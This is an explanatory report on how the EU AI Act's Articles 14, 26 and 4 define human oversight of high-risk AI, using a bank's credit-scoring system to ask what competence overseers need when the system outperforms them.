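# What the EU AI Act expects human overseers to understand, and whether they can when the system is better than they are

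## What the AI Act asks of people who watch AI systems

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, although many of its rules took effect later or have yet to do so. The Act covers organisations that put AI systems on the EU market or use them in the EU, as well as firms elsewhere if people in the Union use the output of their systems. It exempts military systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and private individuals who use AI for personal ends. The European Parliament and Council have amended the Act once, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

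The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes how the law sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they can do. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, which organisations may sell and use only under a long list of conditions, including human oversight. The third covers systems that carry transparency duties, and the fourth covers most AI, which the Act barely affects. The Commission argues that such rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefits claimant was treated unfairly.

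### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

Article 6, as amended in the text given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under one of the EU product safety laws in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, and credit scoring.

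Suppose a bank uses a system that scores how likely consumers are to repay a loan, based on their income and payment behaviour. A loan officer looks at the score and the application, then approves or refuses the loan. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives almost exactly this example of a high-risk system under point 5(b) of Annex III. The category has fairly clear limits. It excludes fraud detection systems, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes, and the Commission also excludes systems that only value collateral or only monitor existing loans.

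The system remains high-risk even though a loan officer is involved. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence the decision. But a score that the officer relies on does influence the decision. The Commission takes the same view of a system that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. The exception also doesn't apply to any system that profiles people, which is hard to avoid in consumer credit. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour or financial situation.

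Two parties share the duties. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation or person using the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If the bank buys its scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system for its own use, it is both and has both sets of duties. The loan officer is the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to carry out human oversight.

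Roughly, the provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to supply the people to do it. The provider must give the deployer instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known limits and the oversight measures. The officer's understanding of the system will come largely from these instructions and whatever training the bank builds on them.

### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

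Article 14, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 2 emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management and data quality. For the bank, the obvious risk is that the score is unfair to some group of applicants in a way that testing did not catch.

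How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a credit-scoring company might include a screen that shows the bank's loan officer which facts about the applicant moved the score most, and it might instruct the bank to have a person look at every refusal.

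Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand properly what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
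- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider must enable these five abilities, but Article 14 does not oblige the loan officer to have or use them. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also means that the five will vary in importance between systems. A stop button matters much more on a machine that moves than on a scoring system, where the bank can ignore the scores and assess applications by hand. Most of what the loan officer can usefully do falls under point (d).

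The five also differ in kind. Points (d) and (e) give the overseer power to act, which a provider can deliver with a button and a text box. Points (a) and (c) concern knowledge, and it is open to argument how deep the understanding in point (a) must be. The power is easy to grant without the knowledge. An officer who can reverse any score, but has no good way of telling which scores to reverse, has all the power point (d) calls for and may do harm with it.

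Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Article 14 has no such rule for credit scoring, so one loan officer per application is enough under that article.

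### Article 26(2): people fit to oversee it

The deployer's part is much shorter. Paragraph 2 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define competence or name any qualification, job title or test. Under paragraph 3, deployers remain free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so within those measures the bank can choose who oversees the system and how to arrange their work.

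Several other duties in the same article depend on someone at the bank paying informed attention. The bank must use the system according to the instructions and monitor how it operates. If it has reason to think that even correct use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell loan applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system.

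Paragraph 5 gives banks one concession. Where EU financial services law already regulates a firm's internal governance, complying with that law counts as fulfilling the duty to monitor the system. The firm must still put competent people in charge of oversight under paragraph 2.

### Article 4: AI literacy

The third provision, Article 4, is broader and less demanding. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk, so it covers a marketing department with a chatbot as well as the loan desk. These organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The measures must take account of what the operators already know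 and of the people on whom they will use the system. Before July 2026, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Under the new text, they must support its development but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

So the bank must support the loan officer's AI literacy because she is a member of staff who uses AI. As she also oversees a high-risk system, she must have the competence that Article 26(2) requires. The European Parliament and Council did not change that paragraph when they softened Article 4.

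### When the duties apply

The three provisions run on different clocks. The dates come from *Article 113* of the Act, as amended.

| Provision | Who must act | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems | 2 February 2025, in its amended form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses (Annex III); 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Annex I) |
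| Article 26(2) | Deployers | High-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

Enforcement of the literacy duty began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The oversight duties are law but do not yet apply to anyone. They will apply to the bank and its software supplier from December 2027, a little under a year from now.

They were due to begin sooner. Most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, mainly because the supporting technical standards were late. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and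 August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard on human oversight to build to. Article 96 of the amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, among others.

If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model of system on the market before the start date, it can keep supplying that model under the old conditions until its design changes significantly. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reads the rule the same way, and adds that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank already using a scoring system in 2026 might therefore escape the oversight duties for some years. It is hard to predict how long, because lenders refit their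 credit models as the economy shifts, and at some point refitting amounts to a significant design change.

The 2026 amendment could also narrow Article 14, but only for regulated products. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These may limit how specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission may do this only where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall, and the Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting. Article 26 is not among the articles that can be limited, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers to a diagnostic system even if the rules for the system's design moved into medical device law. Credit scoring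 is not affected, because it is classed as high-risk for its use.

As of late November 2026, the date for deployers of listed systems was still 2 December 2027. Certain of these deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this obligation begins on the same date and that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

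### The officer and the score

By then the bank will need a loan officer it can defend as competent to oversee the system. The traditional choice is an experienced officer who has read thousands of applications and has a feel for which borrowers get into trouble. That works well while the system is fast but makes more mistakes than she does, because she can spot them from her own knowledge of lending.

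Suppose the bank tests the officer and the system on past loans with known outcomes, and the system makes fewer mistakes in predicting default. She still has the power to override the score, and the bank must still give that power to someone competent. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a standard for how well the overseer must perform compared with the system. What, then, do the two articles require of her and of the bank?

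## What it means to understand a system's capacities and limitations

Point (a) of Article 14(4), the broader of the two points about knowledge, comes closest to answering the loan officer's question. In the text published by the European Commission, the provider must enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to "duly monitor its operation", in order to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Lawmakers rewrote nearly all of this wording between 2021 and 2024. The first draft required much more understanding, so the discarded drafts are a fair guide to how much the Act requires.

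### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's 2021 proposal called for measures that would let overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. No one could meet that standard if it were taken literally. Developers keep discovering what their own systems can and cannot do after release, and a loan officer is unlikely to know more about a scoring system than the company that built it. Others read the phrase less strictly. For example, *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), which broke the proposal down into tasks, took it at the technical level to mean that engineers can accurately describe what the system can and cannot do.

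The member states softened the wording first. In January 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a redraft that dropped the word "fully" (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). In the covering note, France said its changes to paragraph 4 were meant to make clear that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to ensure that they are "not too excessive". The joint negotiating position that ministers adopted that December, issued under the same title (Council of the European Union, 2022), also omitted the reference to anomalies. The Parliament's amendments of June 2023, published beside the Commission's wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, kept the reference to anomalies and added "relevant".

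| Version of point (a) | What the overseer should understand | Purpose of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | To detect and address signs of anomalies "as soon as possible" |
| Council Presidency, January 2022 | "understand the capacities and limitations" | As in 2021 |
| Council, December 2022 | "understand the capacities and limitations" | No stated purpose |
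| Parliament, June 2023 | "be aware of and sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | As in 2021 |
| Act, 2024 | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies" |

Replacing "fully" with "properly" lowered the bar, but it is hard to say by how much because the Act does not define "properly". The negotiators also loosened the monitoring clause. The 2021 draft required overseers to be able to catch signs of trouble as soon as possible. The Act makes this an aim of monitoring and drops "as soon as possible".

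The Presidency's new opening to paragraph 4 probably matters more in practice. In the 2021 proposal, the oversight "measures" had to enable the overseers. Because the deployer carries out some of those measures, a provider and a bank using its system could each blame the other for an officer who didn't understand it. Under the new opening, which the Parliament also adopted, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled". This made point (a) a duty about the product and whatever comes with it.

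The Parliament proposed an exception to point (e), on interrupting the system, for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance, judged by the state of the art. The proposal bears directly on systems that outperform their overseers, but the Act contains no such exception. Lawmakers were aware that an overseer might make things worse, and the version they adopted still gives her the means to intervene.

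### The words as they stand

"Enabled" means that the provider must make it possible for the officer to understand the system, which it can do without ever meeting her. If the scoring company mentions a known weakness only on page 180 of a manual, or describes it in terms only a statistician could follow, it has not enabled her to understand it. If the company explains the weakness clearly and she never opens the manual, it has done its part, and the problem is the bank's under Article 26(2).

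"As appropriate and proportionate" means the depth of understanding can vary with the stakes. An officer who decides on mortgages, where a wrong refusal can keep a family from buying a home, should probably understand the system better than one who handles €300 overdrafts.

"Properly" seems to mean accurately more than completely. A loan officer who thinks a good score guarantees repayment does not properly understand the system. Neither does one who can recite its error rate but doesn't know that the provider measured it only on salaried borrowers.

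The "relevant" capacities and limitations are those that affect risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, because under paragraph 2, oversight exists to reduce those risks. A scoring system may be slow on Monday mornings and inaccurate for people who moved to the country last year. Only the inaccuracy can lead to unfair refusals, so that is the limitation the overseer needs to know about.

"Duly monitor" applies to the system's operation as a whole, not just to individual scores. Suppose the instructions for use state that 3 in every 100 borrowers in the low-risk band default. If the officer approves 100 such loans and three default, the system has worked as described, and it would be strange to say she missed a dysfunction because she didn't pick out the three. But suppose 16 of 200 self-employed borrowers in the band default, when the stated rate would give about six. If borrowers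 default independently, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Either the scores for that group are inaccurate or their trades have hit a slump that the system did not predict, and the bank needs to know in both cases.

She could not have seen this in any one file, or even in a small number of them. If two of 20 self-employed borrowers default, that is more than three times the stated rate, but even at that rate chance alone would produce two or more defaults about one time in eight. To monitor for unexpected performance, a bank therefore has to collect counts across all its officers and wait the months or years that loans take to fail. Those counts cover only the loans the bank made. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the errors that hurt applicants most do not appear in the default figures.

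This broad reading of monitoring fits the Act's preamble. *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for people to be able to oversee how a system functions, ensure that deployers use it as intended, and ensure that its impacts are addressed over its lifecycle. Someone who looks only at the case in front of her can't do much of this.

### What the provider has to disclose

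The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out the minimum contents of the instructions for use. They must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that the deployer can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change that accuracy. For the bank, one such circumstance might be a sharp rise in interest rates, if the provider built the system on loans from a period of cheap credit. The instructions must also describe circumstances of use, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

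The provider must also report performance on specific persons or groups, and give relevant information about the training and test data, but only "when appropriate". It must describe the system's ability to help explain its own output, and must also help deployers interpret that output, but only "where applicable". It is hard to think of a case in credit scoring where reporting performance by group would not be appropriate, because unfairness to some group is the main danger. But the provider decides this first, and it cannot report error rates by ethnicity if it holds no data on applicants' ethnicity.

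An accuracy figure can also satisfy Article 13(3) and be of little use to a loan officer. Providers of credit scores often report the AUC, which is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. An AUC of 0.80 means that the system ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. But the officer is assessing one applicant and needs to know what share of people with that score default, which the AUC doesn't measure.

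Article 13(3) also does not require providers to say how the system compares with the people who would otherwise do the work. A provider can comply in full without telling the bank whether the scores are better than its officers' judgments, so the bank has to run that comparison itself.

### Track record, inner workings, single outputs

"Understanding a system" can mean at least three things: knowing its measured results on past cases with known correct answers, knowing how it works internally, or being able to judge whether a particular output is right. An overseer can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others.

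The loan officer can learn the system's track record in an afternoon. She can do this even though the system predicts default better than she does, because that is one of the things she would learn. Point (a) requires at least this much, because a system's capacities and limitations are mostly what it does well and badly, and Article 13(3) requires the provider to write them down. She also needs to know about some limitations that don't show up in any error rate, such as the system having no field for a job offer the applicant signed yesterday.

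With an old-fashioned scorecard, the officer can add up the points herself, such as those gained for years in the same job or lost for a missed payment. Many newer models combine hundreds of small decision rules, and even their developers couldn't usefully trace a score by hand. The Act does not seem to require overseers to know a system's inner workings. Point (a) mentions capacities and limitations but not mechanisms. The Commission's version of point (c), on interpreting output, would have had overseers take account of "the characteristics of the system", but the Council removed those words. The Parliament wanted Article 13 to enable users to understand a system by "generally knowing how the AI system works and what data it processes", so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected, but the final Article 13 has no such phrase.

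Still, an overseer sometimes can't know a limitation without knowing something about how the system works. If a system relies heavily on postcodes, and postcodes in that city correlate with ethnicity, she has to know which inputs it uses to see the danger of discrimination. The Act's requirement to understand "relevant" capacities and limitations may therefore cover some of the system's inner workings.

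The Act is least clear about single outputs. Point (a) does not mention them. Point (d) gives the officer the power to disregard one "in any particular situation", which suggests lawmakers thought someone would sometimes have grounds to do so. Yet they did not require that she be able to tell a good score from a bad one. Some bad scores are easy to spot. If an applicant earns €3,000 a month and the file lists €300, the officer can see that the score is worthless without knowing anything about credit models. But when the data are correct, the applicant is ordinary and the officer simply disagrees, her disagreement is fairly weak evidence that the score is wrong if the system makes fewer mistakes than she does.

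Point (c), on interpreting the output correctly, requires more than knowing the system's track record. If a loan officer's screen shows 0.08, she has to know that this is an estimated probability of default, over what period, and for what sort of borrower. She could mistake it for the share of the loan that the bank will lose, or for a forecast that this applicant will default, though if the estimate is sound, about 92 in 100 such borrowers will repay. An explanation panel gives her more to misread. If it lists three recent changes of address as the main factor, she has to understand that they moved the score, which doesn't show that moving house makes people default. She can interpret all of this correctly and still not know whether the score should have been 0.03.

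### Knowing enough to act

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that points (a) to (e) only indicate what effective oversight takes. In a dispute, a court would have to ask whether the arrangements meet the general requirement in paragraph 1. On this view, a provider could carefully address all five points and still fall short.

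Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four things an overseer needs. She needs causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects, so a stop button that does nothing doesn't count. She needs self-control, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it out, which a person dulled by hours of uneventful watching may be unable to do. She needs fitting intentions, because someone with bad ones, such as a racist overseeing university admissions, could use her power to do harm. And she needs epistemic access, which they define as sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.

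Epistemic access includes knowing what state the system is in, what risks are present, how the overseer could intervene, what each intervention would lead to and which result would be best. Some of this is knowledge about people and norms rather than the system, such as what makes a refusal unfair. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of it, provided she knows enough to achieve the purpose of oversight. Sterz and colleagues see points (a) and (c) as the Act's version of this condition, and they read (a) as covering the system's limitations though not necessarily all its details. They also find (a) vague compared with the concrete stop button in (e). They point out that Article 14(4) contains nothing about understanding a system's inputs, although the officer needs that understanding to spot the missing zero in an income figure.

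The loan officer who knows only the system's track record has epistemic access to some risks but not others. She knows that the system does badly with recent arrivals and that she can respond by, for example, asking them for more documents. She does not know which of the remaining scores are wrong. Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, the bank can't fairly blame her for errors she had no way to see, although Sterz and colleagues warn against applying their notion of responsibility directly to law.

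Their account gives a court the right questions but doesn't settle how much effectiveness is enough. They say this depends on the context and leave it aside. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether overseers who meet the four conditions catch more errors.

### Overseeing and approving

At many banks, the officer reads the score and the application, then signs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this signature need not be human oversight. They classify human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision can be issued without her, she is part of the process, like a gate. If the process would finish anyway but she can step in to prevent or change the result, she is outside it, like a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, even when it has become routine.

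Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case but does so without real judgment is not an overseer under this definition. A well-prepared person who watches from outside and rarely steps in may protect applicants better, and her decision to leave a score alone can also be oversight.

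The loan officer's role depends on which process one looks at. She is a gate in the lending decision, because no loan goes out without her. But the system produces the credit score without her, and Baum and Laux note that the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. She is outside the scoring process, so she could oversee it if she has the preparation and capacity the role requires. Baum and Laux accept that holding both roles at once is sometimes unavoidable, but they regard it as a problem that designers have to reduce, because the person who runs a process tends to lose the distance she needs to criticise it.

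Lawmakers seem to have expected that an overseer might also be the decision-maker. Point (b), on automation bias, singles out systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", and the overseer who needs that warning is presumably often the person taking the decision. Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms, so their distinction is better evidence of what effective oversight requires than of what a court will demand.

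They add that the overseer's judgment must be at least partly independent of the system she assesses. Their example is an intensive care clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system. Her sense of which patients are in danger now comes partly from the system's warnings, so the system influences her judgment even when she overrides a warning. A loan officer who has seen a score at the top of every file since her first week may be in the same position. If she couldn't have reached the same view of the applicant by other means, her agreement with the score adds little.

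One proposed remedy is to spread oversight over several layers. The officer watches individual decisions, someone else reviews the overall pattern, and another person checks that the organisation meets its legal duties. This has appeal for a bank, because no single officer sees enough defaults to tell that a score is failing. Article 14(4) refers to "natural persons" in the plural, which leaves room for different people to hold different parts of the understanding. But someone must still be able to set aside a particular score, because a reviewer who sees the figures a month later is too late to help that applicant.

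### When nobody can see the reason

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has considered human review of opaque systems at some length once, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), though not under the AI Act. The case concerned an EU directive under which national passenger information units screen airline booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A computer compares the data with databases or with criteria the unit has set in advance. When it finds a match, an official must review the case individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on.

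The Court requires the official doing that review to look for false positives and discriminatory results, and the unit must not pass on a match unless the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. States have to give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the units must set objective criteria for the review. This is much closer to judging a single output than anything in point (a).

The Court then addressed artificial intelligence in paragraphs 194 and 195. It held that the directive, by requiring "pre-determined" criteria, rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Following its Advocate General, the Court added that such technology might also make the individual review redundant. Because AI is opaque, "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program produced a match. The people concerned could then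 lose their right to an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

In this setting, the judges cared about the reasons behind a single output, which is the kind of understanding the AI Act specifies least. Without those reasons, a reviewer can still check whether anything else about the passenger is suspicious, much as a loan officer can check an applicant's payslips. But she can hardly establish that a match was free of discrimination if nobody can find out what triggered it.

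It is uncertain how far the reasoning applies beyond airports. A piece on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, cites the passage in a discussion of algorithms and visa decisions, so some lawyers do see a wider principle in it. But the ban rests on one word in one directive, and it concerns systems that rewrite their own criteria unsupervised. A credit model that stays fixed until the provider releases a new version doesn't do that, and Article 13 requires only enough transparency for the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Court also described the automated screening as having a "fairly substantial" margin of error, partly because it runs on unverified data, and relied on human reviewers to remove the mistakes. It did not have to consider reviewers who make more mistakes than the program.

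## Who counts as competent to oversee a system

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but the Act doesn't define any of the four. A deployer such as a bank can buy a well-documented system and still choose the wrong person to oversee it.

The Act comes closest to defining competence in recital 91. Recitals are the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 91 says overseers should have the competence that their tasks require, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the article with its recitals). AI literacy is therefore part of competence, and "in particular"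 implies that competence includes more. One could also read the sentence as making training and authority parts of competence, but Article 26(2), which is binding, lists them alongside it.

There is little official guidance on the rest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help a bank work out whether its system is high-risk, but not whom to put in charge of it. The Commission planned separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers for 2026, according to a list reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. McClune was still complaining in mid-November, in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026), that nobody says exactly who the competent person is. She writes that it is often a senior worker whom the company let go and then hired back as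 a contractor, at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them.

### What competence consists of

An overseer of a credit-scoring system needs to understand the system, lending, and how her own judgment tends to go wrong. Article 14(4) covers the system and her judgment in its points on understanding, interpretation and automation bias. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26 mentions skill in lending, medicine or recruitment.

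There is still a good case that Article 26(2) requires such skill. Recital 93 says deployers can identify risks the developer did not foresee, because they know more precisely how they will use the system and whom it will affect. A bank knows this mostly through its experienced staff. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also includes items on whether users are qualified in the relevant domain and whether there is an up-to-date matrix of the competencies each role needs. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for the EU institutions whose data protection the EDPS supervises and doesn't interpret the AI Act, so it is only indirect support.

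Suppose the bank gives oversight to the data scientist who maintains its link to the scoring system. He knows that the provider built the system mainly on data from salaried borrowers and that its scores for everyone else are rough. A hop farmer applies for a loan. Almost no money has come into her account since last autumn, and her score is poor. The data scientist knows the score is unreliable for farmers, but he can't tell whether her farm is in trouble, so he can't replace the score with his own assessment.

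A loan officer with 25 years in farm lending would know that brewers pay after the harvest, and would ask to see the contract. But if she knows nothing about the system, she might mark the farmer down for two late payments without realizing that the score already reflects them, and so count them twice. If the bank refuses the loan, the farmer may also have a right under Article 86 to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision, which this officer couldn't give.

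Someone can know both the system and the field and still lack the third part. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives an example from recruitment. An assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes, from experience, that he lacks leadership qualities. She then sees that an algorithm has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter, and starts to doubt herself. Her impression is hard to put into words and the 9 looks exact, although a cover letter is probably worse evidence than an interview. The draft also warns of the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are. It says this often happens when algorithms make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan.

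Article 14(4) mentions over-reliance on a system but not the opposite tendency, unwarranted distrust of it. An overseer who stubbornly reverses sound scores can also harm applicants, so her competence should include knowing about both tendencies, though that knowledge may not change what she does.

Experience in a field does not automatically bring this kind of self-knowledge. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, told Andrews for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that judges are well trained in their own work, but that there is little literature on how to improve their judgment of AI advice. Deployers therefore have little research to draw on when they write training courses.

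Few people will be strong in all three parts. For specialised fields such as medicine, where one person may not be able to master both the field and the algorithm, the Dutch authority suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. The AI Act leaves room for such a team, because Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" in the plural and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. But the team has to be able to confer before the decision is made. The bank has a competent team if the loan officer can ring the data scientist about the hop farmer before she decides. A quarterly review of her files would come too late to help the farmer.

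Under Article 26(3), a deployer remains free to organise its own staff, but it can't change the provider's oversight measures. If the instructions for use call for a person to look at every refusal, the bank may choose who does it and when, but it can't check only one refusal in ten. The people it assigns must still be competent.

### Training, authority and support

The other three elements depend more on the employer than on the overseer. Training has to cover the particular system, because a general course on AI wouldn't tell the officer about that system's weakness with self-employed borrowers. The EDPS checklist recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete.

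The Dutch draft says training should cover, among other things, which inputs matter most, how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and how to tell when an output is probably wrong. It also advises against presenting the algorithm as infallible or as better than humans. That is sensible for most systems, since praise encourages people to stop checking. But if a system does outperform its overseers, the bank would have to hide the truth to avoid calling it better, and the officer would miss the most important fact about how far to trust it. It would be better to give her the measured error rates for the system and for officers like her, including for the groups of applicants where the comparison comes out differently.

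Formal authority to change a system's output doesn't ensure that overseers can use it well. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories, and client advisers had the formal power to change the result. Heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from using it well, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The Dutch draft adds that the advisers' handbook warned that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

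A bank could reproduce this without meaning to. If officers must justify in writing every departure from the score but never have to explain agreeing with it, they will soon learn that agreeing is easier. The bank does need a record of overrides, so it should ask for reasons in a sample of both overrides and agreements. The Dutch authority recommends that employers still check the quality of assessors' work but not punish them for mistakes made in going against the algorithm.

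Support includes time, access to the right information and colleagues to ask. Article 26(2) requires it, but Recital 91 leaves it out. If a bank gives an officer four minutes per application and that isn't enough to oversee the system, the bank has breached the article, even if the officer is competent.

### Two competent people

Article 14(5), the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, uses three of the same four terms, requiring both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them.

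The rule requires a second person, on the theory that two people are less likely to make the same mistake, but it does not raise the level of competence that each person needs. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only about one false match in a hundred. But they are looking at the same blurred photograph and both know that the computer has called it a match, so their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the true rate will be somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten. The Dutch draft cites a British study in which London police officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition, and a second officer who makes the same misjudgment adds little protection.

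Requiring two checkers to agree also means missing more true matches. If each wrongly rejects one true match in ten, again independently, the pair will miss 19 in 100. Lawmakers presumably accepted this because a wrongful arrest is usually worse than a missed identification. The balance is less clear in lending, where requiring a second officer to agree to every approval would also block some good loans.

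### Necessary for what?

The meaning of Article 26(2) depends on the word "necessary", but the Act gives no standard for judging what is necessary. At least three standards are possible, and they lead to quite different results when the system is better than the officer.

If competence is measured against the task, the officer needs whatever it takes to carry out the oversight the bank has assigned her. Recital 91 supports this reading, because it refers to the competence to fulfil "those tasks" properly. Overseeing a system is a different task from predicting default better than the system does, just as a coach can be competent to train a sprinter she could never outrun. On this reading, an officer who checks the income figures, knows which applicants the system handles badly and asks them for more documents may be fully competent, however good the system's scores are.

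This reading would let a deployer shrink the task until anyone qualified. If the bank asks its officer only to check that the form has a signature, a person who can recognise a signature is competent. The provider has to prevent this, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively and that the oversight measures are commensurate with the risks.

A second way to decide how competent an overseer must be is to look at the risk the system poses. We expect more of someone who oversees cancer diagnoses than of someone who oversees the order in which a bank calls back its customers. The EDPS recommends more formal and robust oversight as the risk to individuals grows.

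But Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Suppose the bank's old system wrongly refused 30 of every 1,000 applicants and its new one wrongly refuses 10. The harm to each person is the same and its probability has fallen by two-thirds, so the risk is lower and the overseer would seem to need less competence. Yet her work has become harder, because she now meets a wrong refusal once in 100 files instead of about once in 33, and the remaining mistakes are probably the less obvious ones.

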